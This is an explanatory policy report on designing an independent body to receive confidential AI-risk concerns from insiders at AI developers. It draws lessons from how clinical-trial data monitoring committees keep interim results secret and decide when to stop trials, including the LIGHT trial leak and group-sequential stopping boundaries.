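# Designing an independent body to receive confidential AI risk concerns

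## What is the proposed body, and why compare it with clinical trials?

An independent body for confidential AI risk concerns would be an organisation outside the AI companies to which people inside them could report a danger without making it public. Its members would have a duty of secrecy. They would assess how serious the danger was and, if convinced, act on it. The idea has had supporters since at least 2024, though most have given it a sentence or two within a larger proposal. Who would sit on such a body, what it could lawfully see and what power it would have are still mostly open questions.

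In this report, the *recipient body* is the organisation just described. An *insider* is a current or former employee, contractor or adviser of an AI developer who knows things the public does not. A *concern* is an insider's report that something at a developer may cause serious harm, whether or not it breaks a law. The definition covers legal conduct because much of what worries insiders is legal. *Capture* is the process by which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, and any body that depends on AI companies for money, staff or information risks it.

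The closest working model may be medicine's *data monitoring committee*, a small group of independent experts who see a clinical trial's secret results while the trial is running and can advise stopping it. Nobody appears to have published a design that adapts this model for AI insiders, so whether it would work for them is an open question, and there are good reasons to suspect that parts of it will not.

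### The insider's dilemma

Someone at a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) may come to believe that the company is about to do something dangerous. The easiest course is to say nothing, which lets the insider keep their job and shares but does nothing to reduce the danger.

Most people who speak up start by complaining internally. In *Call on AI Companies* (2025), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme showing that three-quarters of award winners had first raised the matter inside their own organisations. They all later went outside, so the internal route had presumably failed them, and the figure doesn't show how often it works. AI staff who spoke to AIWI did not expect much from internal reporting. One anticipated "subtle,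 indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified that he tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*). He said Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals.

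The remaining option is to resign and warn the public, as Jacob Coxon did on 8 September 2026. Coxon had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his to keep.

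The warning got results that an internal memo could not have. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). On 5 October, Coxon appeared voluntarily before the New York City Council and said humanity would "more likely than not" lose control of these systems.

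It is hard to say what Coxon disclosed. He told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully, a worrying but general claim. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors; he feared what the pressure to race would do later. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a polemic on the campaign site Pull the Plug, complains that Coxon gave little detail and no evidence, and dismisses the episode as hype. The complaint is fair, but it does not show that the episode was hype, because someone reading Coxon's posts could not tell whether he had no specific evidence or had some and withheld it because his contract required him to.

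### Why going public is a poor tool

An insider who does have specific evidence is in a worse position, first of all legally. AI companies bind their staff with confidentiality agreements, which can be very broad. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, distinguishes trade secrets, which are facts about how a system works that another organisation could use to copy it, from confidential information, which is anything about the company that is not public. Confidentiality agreements tend to treat the two alike. Under the broad definition, Saunders points out in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, an employee whose colleagues openly say that they don't care whether their system makes fair decisions could not repeat this outside the company, although a rival would learn nothing from it. Companies also go to court over secrets. Attorneys quoted in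 Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describe trade-secret litigation as a powerful tool against competitors and former employees.

Whistleblower law bars employers from punishing people for certain reports, called *protected disclosures*, but these are mostly reports of lawbreaking. A developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy may not have broken any law, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Some newer rules, including the EU's AI Act, partly close this gap.

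Disclosure itself can also cause harm. Someone who proves in public that a model can help with a cyberattack may show attackers how to use it for one. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that details of a concrete vulnerability go first to the people who can fix it. ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, an early policy page from the evaluation group now called METR, warns that publishing full details of how the group tests for dangerous capabilities could make such capabilities easier to develop.

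When an insider adds detail to a claim, it becomes easier to check, but publishing it is also more likely to be illegal or dangerous. A warning as general as Coxon's is fairly safe to publish, but outsiders can do little with it except decide whether they trust him. The argument for a recipient body is that insiders could give it the details without making them public.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

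The best-known request for such a body came out of a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. The terms would have barred criticism indefinitely, even if it drew only on public facts, according to Bullock and Arnold (2025) in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

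On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024). Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay or shares.
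2. The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let employees take concerns to the public as well as to those same recipients, so long as trade secrets stay protected.
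4. The company will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the last of these, the signatories accept that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it before going public, but that until then they should remain free to take their concerns to the public. This gives a developer a selfish reason to want a credible recipient body, because it could then fairly ask its staff to go there first.

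The letter barely defines the "appropriate independent organization", but Saunders, who signed it, gives more detail. He says the company should have no way to reward the organisation for playing problems down, and the organisation should have a duty to protect what it hears. It should receive concerns at the same time as the board and any relevant regulator, so that someone without a conflict of interest also evaluates them. In his example of a good system, a report goes to every director, an employee of a regulator, and a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory power. He contrasts this with a phone line to a single board member, who can tell who is calling and can keep an embarrassing report quiet. He also imagines a company policy under which an employee who has heard nothing after 30 days may talk to a reporter, revealing as little as possible.

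Saunders would like the organisation to have enough standing to announce that it has received several confidential concerns, that it cannot share the details, and that it thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly on a named issue. Coxon gave a very similar warning, also without the evidence, but the organisation's would come from people who had examined the evidence, had perhaps heard from more than one insider, and had nothing to gain either way. The warning would be credible only if the public believed this about them, which is why capture would be so damaging.

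More than two years later, insiders are still asking for basic protections. In November 2026, AI researchers at Google wanted the company to remove contract clauses that they said could silence warnings (International Business Times, *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses*, 2026). Before the October hearing, Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, encouraged AI employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, 2026). The offer was reasonable, but a city legislature seems poorly suited to receive confidential technical information about a frontier model.

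### A hotline and a trusted committee

Two early sketches go a little further than the letter. One, MIT Technology Review's *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (2024), argued for a telephone service that AI workers could call to talk through a worry. AIWI now runs a similar service called Third Opinion. An insider submits a question through the anonymity network Tor and chooses independent experts together with AIWI, which then arranges an anonymous exchange between the insider and the experts. The insider reveals no confidential information at any point.

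That restriction keeps the service safe for its users, but it also means the experts can only tell an insider whether something of that kind would be alarming, and can't find out whether it is happening.

The other sketch is a standing committee of AI safety specialists whom researchers would trust with the secret. Suppose a researcher at a large technology company comes across an algorithm that looks like a big jump in capability, with no matching safety measures. The police would probably not recognise a crime or an imminent threat. Publishing would expose a business secret, and the algorithm might be an information hazard, meaning knowledge that does harm simply by spreading. Or the researcher might have a promising idea and not know whether it is safe to discuss openly. In both cases the committee would hear the whole story and give an opinion, and it would not need legal authority to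 be useful.

This is closer to a recipient body, but it falls short in two ways. Even if the committee is trustworthy, a researcher who tells it a business secret could still be breaching their contract. The committee also gives its opinion back to the researcher, who is then better informed but has the same options as before.

### The clinical-trial model

In a typical trial of a new drug, some patients receive the drug and others a comparison treatment, and often neither they nor their doctors know which. Someone has to check the results before the trial ends, because if the drug is killing patients or saving them, it would be wrong to continue for years without knowing. A data monitoring committee does this instead of the sponsor, the company or agency that runs and pays for the trial, because the sponsor may gain from a favourable result. The committee's members see unblinded data, meaning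 they can tell which treatment each patient received, and they advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. They otherwise keep the results to themselves, under written rules that everyone agreed beforehand.

The AI case resembles a clinical trial in three ways. The important facts are secret, for both good and self-serving reasons. The company that holds them has a large stake in them. Hilton and colleagues wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and when Coxon resigned, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Finally, the right response to the facts might be to stop something expensive. Medicine deals with this by letting a few disinterested people see everything, which neither the hotline nor an open letter can do.

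The comparison with clinical trials could fail in at least three ways. A trial committee receives complete data, on a schedule, from a sponsor that has agreed to provide it. An insider reports only what he or she happened to see, and another team may hold the document that would explain it. The report comes whenever the insider can no longer tolerate the situation, quite possibly against the company's wishes.

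The evidence also differs in kind. A trial assigns the drug at random, so a large enough difference in deaths between the groups points to the drug as the cause. Nobody can run a frontier developer twice, once with the worrying practice and once without. Bommasani and colleagues drew this contrast with medicine in 2025, when they wrote that AI evaluation still lacked a rigorous science. At the New York hearing, Menin asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that she didn't know, and that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1% or 20%, since no such level was acceptable. She may well be right ethically, but a committee could not use her answer to set a threshold for stopping.

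Finally, a trial committee has the backing of a regulator. A sponsor that ignored advice to stop a trial would eventually have to explain itself to the agency whose approval it needs to sell the drug. American AI developers face no check this strong. ABC News describes the agreement that President Trump signed with them in September 2026 as a series of voluntary steps that largely lets them police themselves. If a developer ignored a recipient body's advice, the body's only recourse might be the public statement Saunders had in mind, which would leave out the details.

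## How does a data monitoring committee keep trial results secret?

Early randomised trials had little secrecy. The investigators, the funder or a steering committee watched the results as they came in, often alongside many other people, and had no accepted numerical rule for when to stop. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, adds that it was not uncommon for trials to end as soon as the difference between the groups became statistically significant. Early differences often shrink as more data come in, so some of the treatments that looked effective in these trials probably were not.

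In 1967, the Greenberg Report, written by outside advisers to the US National Institutes of Health, proposed a formal committee to review a trial's results while the trial was running. The advisers doubted that the people designing and running a trial could judge its results objectively. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recounts this history in its guidance for sponsors, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs in men who had survived a heart attack, was among the first to use such a committee.

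Data monitoring committees became common in drug companies' trials only in the 1990s, according to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the FDA's proposed replacement for its 2006 guidance. FDA rules still require a committee only for certain emergency trials that enrol patients without their consent.

### One review, step by step

Suppose a company is testing a new diabetes drug against a placebo. People with diabetes have more heart attacks than other people, so nobody can tell from a single heart attack in the trial whether the drug caused it. If the drug does cause heart attacks, the only sign will be a higher count in one group, and somebody has to see the two groups' results separately to notice it. The data monitoring committee does this, and most of the procedure around it exists to prevent anyone else from doing so.

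The committee works under a charter, a set of written rules that either the company or the committee drafts and the other agrees to, ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter sets when the committee meets, what data it will see, who may attend each part of a meeting, and who besides the members may see interim results. In its 2024 draft guidance, the FDA also wants the charter to cover where to store the reports and how to send them.

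Both sides settle all this early because if someone changes a rule after seeing the results, the change will look like a response to them, even if it isn't. But DeMets (2013), in *Data monitoring committees*, complains that charters have come to resemble legal contracts that committees must follow strictly, although in practice they often can't.

Before each committee meeting, a statistician combines the trial's records with the list of who received which treatment. In the arrangement the FDA prefers, this statistician (or a small team, in a big trial) has no part in running the trial, and nobody else outside the committee sees the combined data. The statistician then writes a report in two parts. The open part gives figures pooled across all treatments, such as how many patients have joined, how many have dropped out and how late the hospitals are with their data. The closed part compares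 the treatment groups. Its printed pages often call them just Group A and Group B, in case a copy is lost, and the members get the key separately.

Some people argue that the members shouldn't have the key either, since they would judge more objectively without it. The FDA disagrees. Side effects can reveal which group took the drug, so hiding the groups would mean using different group codes for the side effects and the benefits. The members could then no longer weigh harm against benefit, which is their main job.

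The meeting begins with an open session. Company staff attend, and investigators or FDA officials may too. They know the trial better than the committee does and can warn it, for instance, that the hospitals have had trouble collecting a particular measurement. Everyone works from the open part of the report. Even pooled figures can be revealing. If the planners expected 100 deaths by this point and there have been 70, the drug may be working, or the patients may have been healthier than assumed. The FDA therefore advises sponsors to share pooled outcome data only with people who need them to do their jobs.

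Then the company leaves, and the members discuss the comparison between the groups with only the statistician present. But the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government funder, kept its staff in the closed sessions of the Women's Health Initiative, a group of large trials in older women. According to Ellenberg, the institute refused to let the committee discuss its recommendations alone and at times pressed members about what to recommend. It has since changed its policy to permit private sessions. The institute had no drug to sell, so sponsors evidently can have noncommercial reasons for wanting to stay.

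The committee keeps separate minutes for the two sessions. The closed minutes record the comparison and the reasons for the recommendation, and they generally stay within the committee until the trial ends. The FDA may then ask for them, so members deliberate in secret but know that someone may check their reasoning later. A recipient body could use a similar delayed check, but it would have to decide when the delay should end, because it has no equivalent to the end of a trial and an insider's name may never become safe to reveal.

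The company usually receives only one sentence from the committee. The FDA offers a model: "The DMC recommends that the study continue as designed." A committee sends this sentence whether it has just seen the drug doing better than the control or has just seen four extra deaths in the drug group and decided to wait for more data. The wording is deliberately bland and stays the same after each review, so the company can't infer anything from a change. If the members wrote "continue, no concerns" in March and only "continue" in September, the company would reasonably wonder what had changed.

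The company can infer a little from a recommendation to continue. It knows the stopping boundary, which is the strength of evidence at which the committee would normally advise ending the trial, so it can infer that the results have probably not crossed it. That usually leaves a wide range of possible results. When the committee wants a change, it has to explain why, and the FDA advises it to give the company only the minimum data needed to make a decision.

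A recipient body would find the fixed sentence harder to use. Trial committees meet on a known schedule, so the timing of a message reveals nothing. Insiders raise concerns at unpredictable times, and a developer that received a letter a week later would start looking for the person who had talked. The body could instead send every developer the same letter each quarter, whether or not anyone had come forward. That would protect insiders only until the body had a concern to raise and needed to write something different. Trial committees don't have this problem when they advise stopping a trial, because there is no informant for the company to look for.

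### Why the sponsor stays blind

A company can spend years paying for a trial without being allowed to see the interim results. One reason is that it would learn less from them than it thinks, because they rest on few events and fluctuate. The FDA warns that when the data are examined several times, there is a substantial chance that a useless drug will appear significantly better than placebo at least once. Companies would like to use interim results to decide whether to build a factory or start another trial, but the agency says that plans based on such imprecise numbers are often poor.

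Knowing the results also changes how people run the trial. A doctor who has heard that the drug seems to be working may recruit different patients or monitor existing ones differently. The company faces a subtler problem, because trials last for years and other research may give it a good reason to change the design. Ellenberg imagines a trial that measures whether a drug improves heart failure. Halfway through, another team reports that a similar drug has little effect on heart failure but helps patients live longer. The company would sensibly want to make survival its main measure instead. If its staff already know that survival looks good in their own trial, nobody can tell whether they are responding to the new research or choosing a measure that favors their drug. Staying blind leaves the company freer to manage its trial, because it can make the same change without suspicion.

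Even one person who knows the trial results can be a problem. In its 2006 guidance, the FDA worries that employees who keep the results secret might still reveal something, or seem to, by a facial expression.

Anyone at a listed company who knows how an important trial is going has information that investors would pay for, and can't safely buy or sell the company's shares. The FDA lists protection from "securities issues" among the advantages of keeping a commercial sponsor blind. Members of a recipient body would be in the same position once a frontier developer is publicly traded, because a credible file of concerns about it would be worth a lot of money to a trader.

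The FDA accepts some exceptions. If a treatment is very toxic, the company may need to follow the safety results closely to protect patients. A company with another compelling need should submit written questions, preferably ones the committee can answer yes or no, and should limit the answers to named employees who then stay out of running the trial. For example, it might ask whether the drug's effect is larger or smaller in one subgroup than in the whole trial, and receive a one-word answer.

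Most of this reasoning does not carry over to AI. Nobody can keep a developer blind to what happens in its own offices, and some of its managers usually already know the facts an insider reports, but the developer must not find out who reported them. The yes-or-no technique might still be useful, since a recipient body will sometimes need to question a developer without showing how much it has heard.

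### The LIGHT trial

The best evidence for this secrecy comes from LIGHT, a trial that failed to keep its results secret. LIGHT tested a weight-loss pill, sold in the United States as Contrave, that combines two older drugs, naltrexone and bupropion. In earlier trials the pill had slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate, so before approving it the FDA wanted to know whether it caused heart attacks, strokes or deaths from heart disease. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) reports that the trial randomly assigned 8,910 overweight or obese patients at 266 American centres to the pill or a placebo, and counted how many in each group had one of these events.

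The main result was a *hazard ratio*, which compares how fast events happen in two groups. A ratio of 1 means patients on the drug have events at the same rate as patients on placebo. A ratio of 2 means their rate is twice as high, and 0.59 means it is 41% lower. The usual calculation assumes the ratio stays roughly constant over the trial. In LIGHT, the two groups were almost the same size and the investigators followed them for the same length of time, so dividing the drug group's event count by the placebo group's gives nearly the same answer.

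Since any such estimate may be off, the FDA set its requirements in terms of the *confidence interval*, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. After about 87 of the planned 378 events, the company had to rule out a doubling of risk by showing that the top of this range was below 2.0. The FDA could then approve the drug while the trial continued to its end, when the top of the range had to be below 1.4.

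This two-stage plan required an exception to the usual secrecy because the company needed the quarter-way results for its application. The committee, the company and the academics leading the trial agreed on a data access plan. A small team at the company would see the results, file the application and have nothing more to do with the trial. Everyone else, including the company's business leadership, would remain blind, and the FDA promised to keep the results confidential.

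In November 2013 the committee gave the company the interim results, which were very good. The FDA approved the drug in September 2014, but complained publicly that far more people inside and outside the company had learned the interim results than the application required. According to TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*, these people included additional business partners. The FDA said that because of this breach it would not accept LIGHT as proof that the drug met the 1.4 limit, but it still encouraged the company to finish the trial.

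In March 2015 the numbers became public. Orexigen, the original sponsor, released them through a patent that claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk, and through a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. News outlets reported that a diet pill protected the heart. By then the committee had a halfway analysis, which only its members and their statisticians had seen, and the picture in it was much less flattering. Nissen and colleagues later published all the looks at the data:

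| Share of planned events | Patients with an event, placebo | Patients with an event, drug | Hazard ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59 | 35 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.90 (95%) |
| 50% | 102 | 90 | 0.88 | 0.57 to 1.34 (99.7%) |
| 64% (trial ended) | 124 | 119 | 0.95 | 0.65 to 1.38 (99.7%) |

(The later intervals use a stricter level, to allow for repeated looks at the data.)

Subtracting the first row from the last shows that the pattern reversed after the quarter-way analysis, when 84 patients on the drug had an event, compared with 65 on placebo. A gap of that size could easily be chance, and announcing that the drug harms the heart would be as wrong as the earlier announcement that it protects the heart.

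The early benefit also looks odd. Much of it came from cardiovascular deaths, of which there were 19 in the placebo group and 5 in the drug group. Most of that difference was among patients who had already stopped taking their pills (12 deaths against 1), and it is hard to see how the drug could have protected them.

The academics who led the trial concluded that the release had ruined it. On 12 May 2015 they recommended ending it, and both Orexigen and Takeda, which had taken over as sponsor, agreed. The academics had argued for secrecy, but they published some of the halfway results because they found that fuller disclosure was the only good way to correct the misleading impression the patent had created. A recipient body could face the same choice between secrecy and fuller disclosure if a developer published only the reassuring half of a file.

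LIGHT is only one trial, and Nissen was hardly neutral, since he chaired the committee that ended it. But the shrinking hazard ratio doesn't depend on his word, and it shows clearly that interim results can mislead. The claim that the trial had to end has weaker support. Nissen told TCTMD that the committee had not wanted to stop the trial but had no choice. That was a judgement about whether a trial could still give a trustworthy answer once everyone had heard its interim results. The judgement may well have been right, but it can't be tested because nobody can rerun LIGHT without the leak.

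LIGHT could rule out a doubling of risk but could not settle whether the pill raised risk by a factor of 1.4, and Nissen and colleagues estimated that a new trial would need at least three to four years. Orexigen did begin another placebo-controlled trial, but MedPath's *Naltrexone/Bupropion Cardiovascular Outcomes Study*, a copy of the registry entry, lists that trial as terminated too. More recently, *Cardiovascular safety of fixed-dose extended-release naltrexone/bupropion in clinical practice* used health records to compare about 12,500 people who started the pill with about 12,200 who started another diet drug, lorcaserin. The pill group had 0.77 events per 1,000 person-years and the lorcaserin group had 1.03. That is mildly reassuring, but the study can't replace the trial that LIGHT was meant to be, because doctors and patients chose the treatments and nobody took a placebo.

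The committee and its outside statisticians apparently kept the secret throughout. The leak came through the company, which had the numbers because the plan allowed a few of its staff to see them. For a body that receives AI risk concerns, exceptions to its confidentiality rules are probably a bigger worry than its members. One such exception would be an arrangement to show a developer part of the evidence so that it can reply.

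### What the guidance asks for

The two FDA documents say, in almost the same words, that in general only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports should see results split by treatment. The 2024 draft is stricter in several details. In 2006 the agency allowed for sponsors that insisted on attending closed sessions, and suggested that the committee then hold a further "executive" session by itself. The draft omits this fallback and limits the closed session to the members and the statistician. It says that written confidentiality procedures *should* go into the charter, where the 2006 document said they *may*. It also states outright that labelling the groups A and B does not make the data blind.

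Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold (2024) compare the two texts in *How to Run DMC?*, a post on the FDA Law Blog. They point out that the draft adds wording that the statistician should be "clearly firewalled" and have no role in changing how the trial runs. They also notice that the FDA seems to want more contact with committees. In 2006 it expected to approach them only rarely, over urgent matters. The draft drops that restriction, so the agency could ask for a meeting whenever it has relevant and important safety information.

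The draft also widens access by providing for a separate group that reviews safety reports and may see which treatment a patient received, as long as it does not see whether the drug is working. It keeps a suggestion from 2006 that the committees of closely related trials could share confidential results when an unexpected danger appears in one of them. This suggestion may be useful for AI, because insiders at two developers could each report half of the same problem, and a recipient body that kept their files apart would not notice the connection.

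The FDA had not finalized the draft by mid-2026. On its website, it described the draft as "not final nor is it in effect" and still marked the 2006 guidance as final.

Drug regulators and companies agree on common international standards through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The FDA draft cites the second revision of the ICH's good clinical practice guideline, E6(R2), which the ICH replaced with E6(R3) in January 2025. The new version still lets the sponsor decide whether to have a committee, and it gives much less detail than the FDA does on how to run one. Its main addition on secrecy is a section on data governance, under which sponsors and investigators should protect blinding when they design computer systems, set up user accounts and transfer data. This is sensible, because a careless login setting can unblind a trial.

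FDA guidance is not binding, and "should" in it means only that the agency recommends a practice. Sponsors mostly comply because the FDA also decides whether to accept their trials. It punished a breach of confidentiality in the LIGHT trial by refusing to count the trial towards the 1.4 requirement, six months before the numbers became public. A body receiving AI risk concerns would need another way to penalize breaches of confidentiality.

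### Who should prepare the secret report?

Statisticians have argued for years about who should prepare the closed report. Traditionally, the trial's main statistician did, having helped to design the trial and while still helping to run it. The *independent statistician model* instead uses two people. One works with the trial team and stays blind, while the other sees the results split by treatment group and deals only with the committee.

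The case for having a second statistician prepare the closed report is strongest when the trial team wants to change the trial midway. The main statistician takes part in that discussion, and would know which change would make the drug look better if he or she had also prepared the report. The FDA considers it essentially impossible for that knowledge not to influence what the statistician says, and silence or a glance may also reveal something. If the statistician is also an employee, and the company faces an expensive decision that the secret results would settle, both are in a very awkward position.

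The argument against using an outside statistician is that a newcomer may not know why one hospital's figures look odd or what a committee member is asking, which can leave the committee badly informed. The FDA acknowledges that the traditional arrangement has mostly worked well and that mid-trial changes are infrequent. It also acknowledges that an outside statistician paid by the company may feel some of the same pressures as an employee.

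Ellenberg describes a compromise in which the main statistician keeps preparing the closed reports. If the team starts to consider a design change, it brings in a second statistician who has not seen the results to handle it. The committee keeps the main statistician's expertise, and the many trials whose design never changes don't need a second statistician. The weakness is that, before the second statistician joins, the person best placed to suggest a change or let the idea drop is the main statistician, who already knows the results.

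By 2012, Ellenberg thought opinion was moving towards keeping interim results from the people who run a trial, and the FDA's "firewalled" wording is consistent with that. The evidence seems to support this separation, provided the independent statistician gets enough time and access to learn the trial properly, which both sides ask for. A body receiving AI risk concerns would face a harder version of the problem. Someone will have to turn an insider's account into a file that the members can assess, and the people best able to do it are those who know the developer's systems from the inside. Many of them still work for the developer, hold its shares or have friends on the team in question.

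## How does a committee decide to recommend stopping a trial?

The members have to decide whether anything in the closed report is a good enough reason to end the trial. DeMets lists four grounds for stopping: harm, overwhelming benefit, futility and information from outside the trial.

Clear benefit can be as pressing a reason to stop a trial as harm. In one French and American trial, doctors gave pregnant women with HIV either the drug AZT or a placebo to test whether AZT would protect their babies. They planned to enrol 636 mothers and babies. After 363 births, 13 babies in the AZT group and 40 in the placebo group had HIV. Continuing to full enrolment would have meant more infected babies in the placebo group.

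A trial is futile when it is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. One common measure is *conditional power*, the chance that the final result will be significant, given the results so far and some assumption about the patients still to come. In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) put the usual cut-off at 10 to 20%. They describe a trial of intensive blood-sugar control after a stroke that stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. About 21% of patients in each treatment group had done well.

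Outside evidence usually comes from another trial, which may answer the question first or show that a related drug is dangerous. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* (Dworkin, Evans and colleagues, 2020) adds practical reasons to stop, such as slow recruitment, poor data or a lack of money. For a body that receives AI risk concerns, harm and outside evidence are the grounds with obvious counterparts, since an insider is unlikely to report in confidence that a model works better than expected.

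### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers call a difference between two groups significant at the 5% level if a treatment with no effect would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. That 5% applies to a single look at the data. A committee that looks five times and stops at the first significant result has a greater than 5% chance of stopping a trial when the treatment has no effect.

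The lecture slides in the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023) give the chance of at least one false alarm when the treatment does nothing and the looks are evenly spaced:

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |

Five separate trials of a useless drug would give at least one false alarm 22.6% of the time. Five looks at one trial would do so somewhat less often, because each look includes all the patients from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. But the chance of a false alarm rises with each look, and enough looks would eventually produce a significant result for any useless drug.

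Statisticians showed in the 1960s that checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm, but few doctors could follow their papers. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with explaining the problem to non-statisticians in a two-page note. He also proposed a remedy, a stricter significance level at every look. With ten looks, a level of 1.07% each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

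Ciolino and colleagues show how unreliable an early finding can be. They simulated a trial in which the treatment had no effect and 30% of patients in either group were expected to do well. About 40% of the way through, with 143 patients in each group, 45 had done well in one group and 29 in the other. That difference was statistically significant, but it had not been when each group had one fewer patient. By the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, which meant very little because the groups were much larger.

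### Stopping boundaries

A stopping boundary is usually a value of the *z-score*, which is the difference between the groups divided by the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. When the groups are the same size and the outcome is death, the z-score can be estimated by dividing the difference between the two death counts by the square root of the total number of deaths. This works because each death is about equally likely to occur in either group if the drug does nothing. If the data are analyzed only once, a z-score of 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

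The O'Brien-Fleming rule, from 1979, sets a very high boundary at the first look and lowers it at each later one. For five looks, the first boundary is a z-score of 4.56, and each later boundary is 4.56 divided by the square root of the look's number. The older Haybittle-Peto rule requires a z-score of 3 at every interim look and almost the ordinary level at the end. The table applies both rules to an imaginary trial planned for 200 deaths, with a look after every 40.

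| Look | Deaths so far | O'Brien-Fleming boundary | Smallest split that crosses it | Haybittle-Peto boundary | Smallest split that crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4.56 | 35 v 5 | 3.00 | 30 v 10 |
| 2 | 80 | 3.23 | 55 v 25 | 3.00 | 54 v 26 |
| 3 | 120 | 2.63 | 75 v 45 | 3.00 | 77 v 43 |
| 4 | 160 | 2.28 | 95 v 65 | 3.00 | 99 v 61 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.04 | 115 v 85 | 1.99 | 115 v 85 |

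Suppose that at the second look there have been 52 deaths on placebo and 28 on the drug. The z-score is the gap of 24 divided by the square root of the 80 total deaths, or about 2.68. In a trial with a single look this would be strong evidence, because a useless drug would produce a gap at least this large in either direction less than 1% of the time. But the boundary at the second look is 3.23, so the committee would normally let the trial continue. The same z-score at the fourth look would cross the boundary.

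In the O'Brien-Fleming column, the gap needed is 30 deaths at every look, which is nearly all the deaths by the first look but a modest share of them by the last. The AZT trial would have crossed the boundary easily, because its z-score was 4.03 a little past halfway, and even the stricter boundary for the second of five looks is only 3.23.

Haybittle-Peto is easier to use and works whenever the committee meets. Its weakness is that the threshold drops suddenly at the final look. In the imaginary trial, a split of 98 to 62 at the fourth look would not be enough to stop. If the drug then did slightly worse than placebo among the last 40 deaths, the final split could be 115 to 85, which counts as a success. The committee would then be accepting a weaker result than the one it had turned down. The O'Brien-Fleming boundary falls as steeply as a boundary can without allowing this.

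A third rule, Pocock's, uses the same boundary at every look, which is 2.41 when there are five looks. It would have stopped the imaginary trial at 52 to 28. But because the boundary is still 2.41 at the end, the trial needs more patients to have the same chance of success. In a University of Washington lecture's example with four looks, a trial that would need 165 patients per group without monitoring needs 168 under an O'Brien-Fleming plan and about 195 under a Pocock plan. Pocock recommends against using his own method, according to the lecture.

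O'Brien-Fleming and Pocock both assume evenly spaced looks, which are hard to arrange when nobody knows how fast patients will die. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed a more flexible method, the *spending function*. Before the trial starts, the planners draw a curve showing how much of the permitted false-alarm rate the committee may have "spent" by the time any given share of the expected deaths has happened. The amount available when the committee meets then determines the boundary for that meeting.

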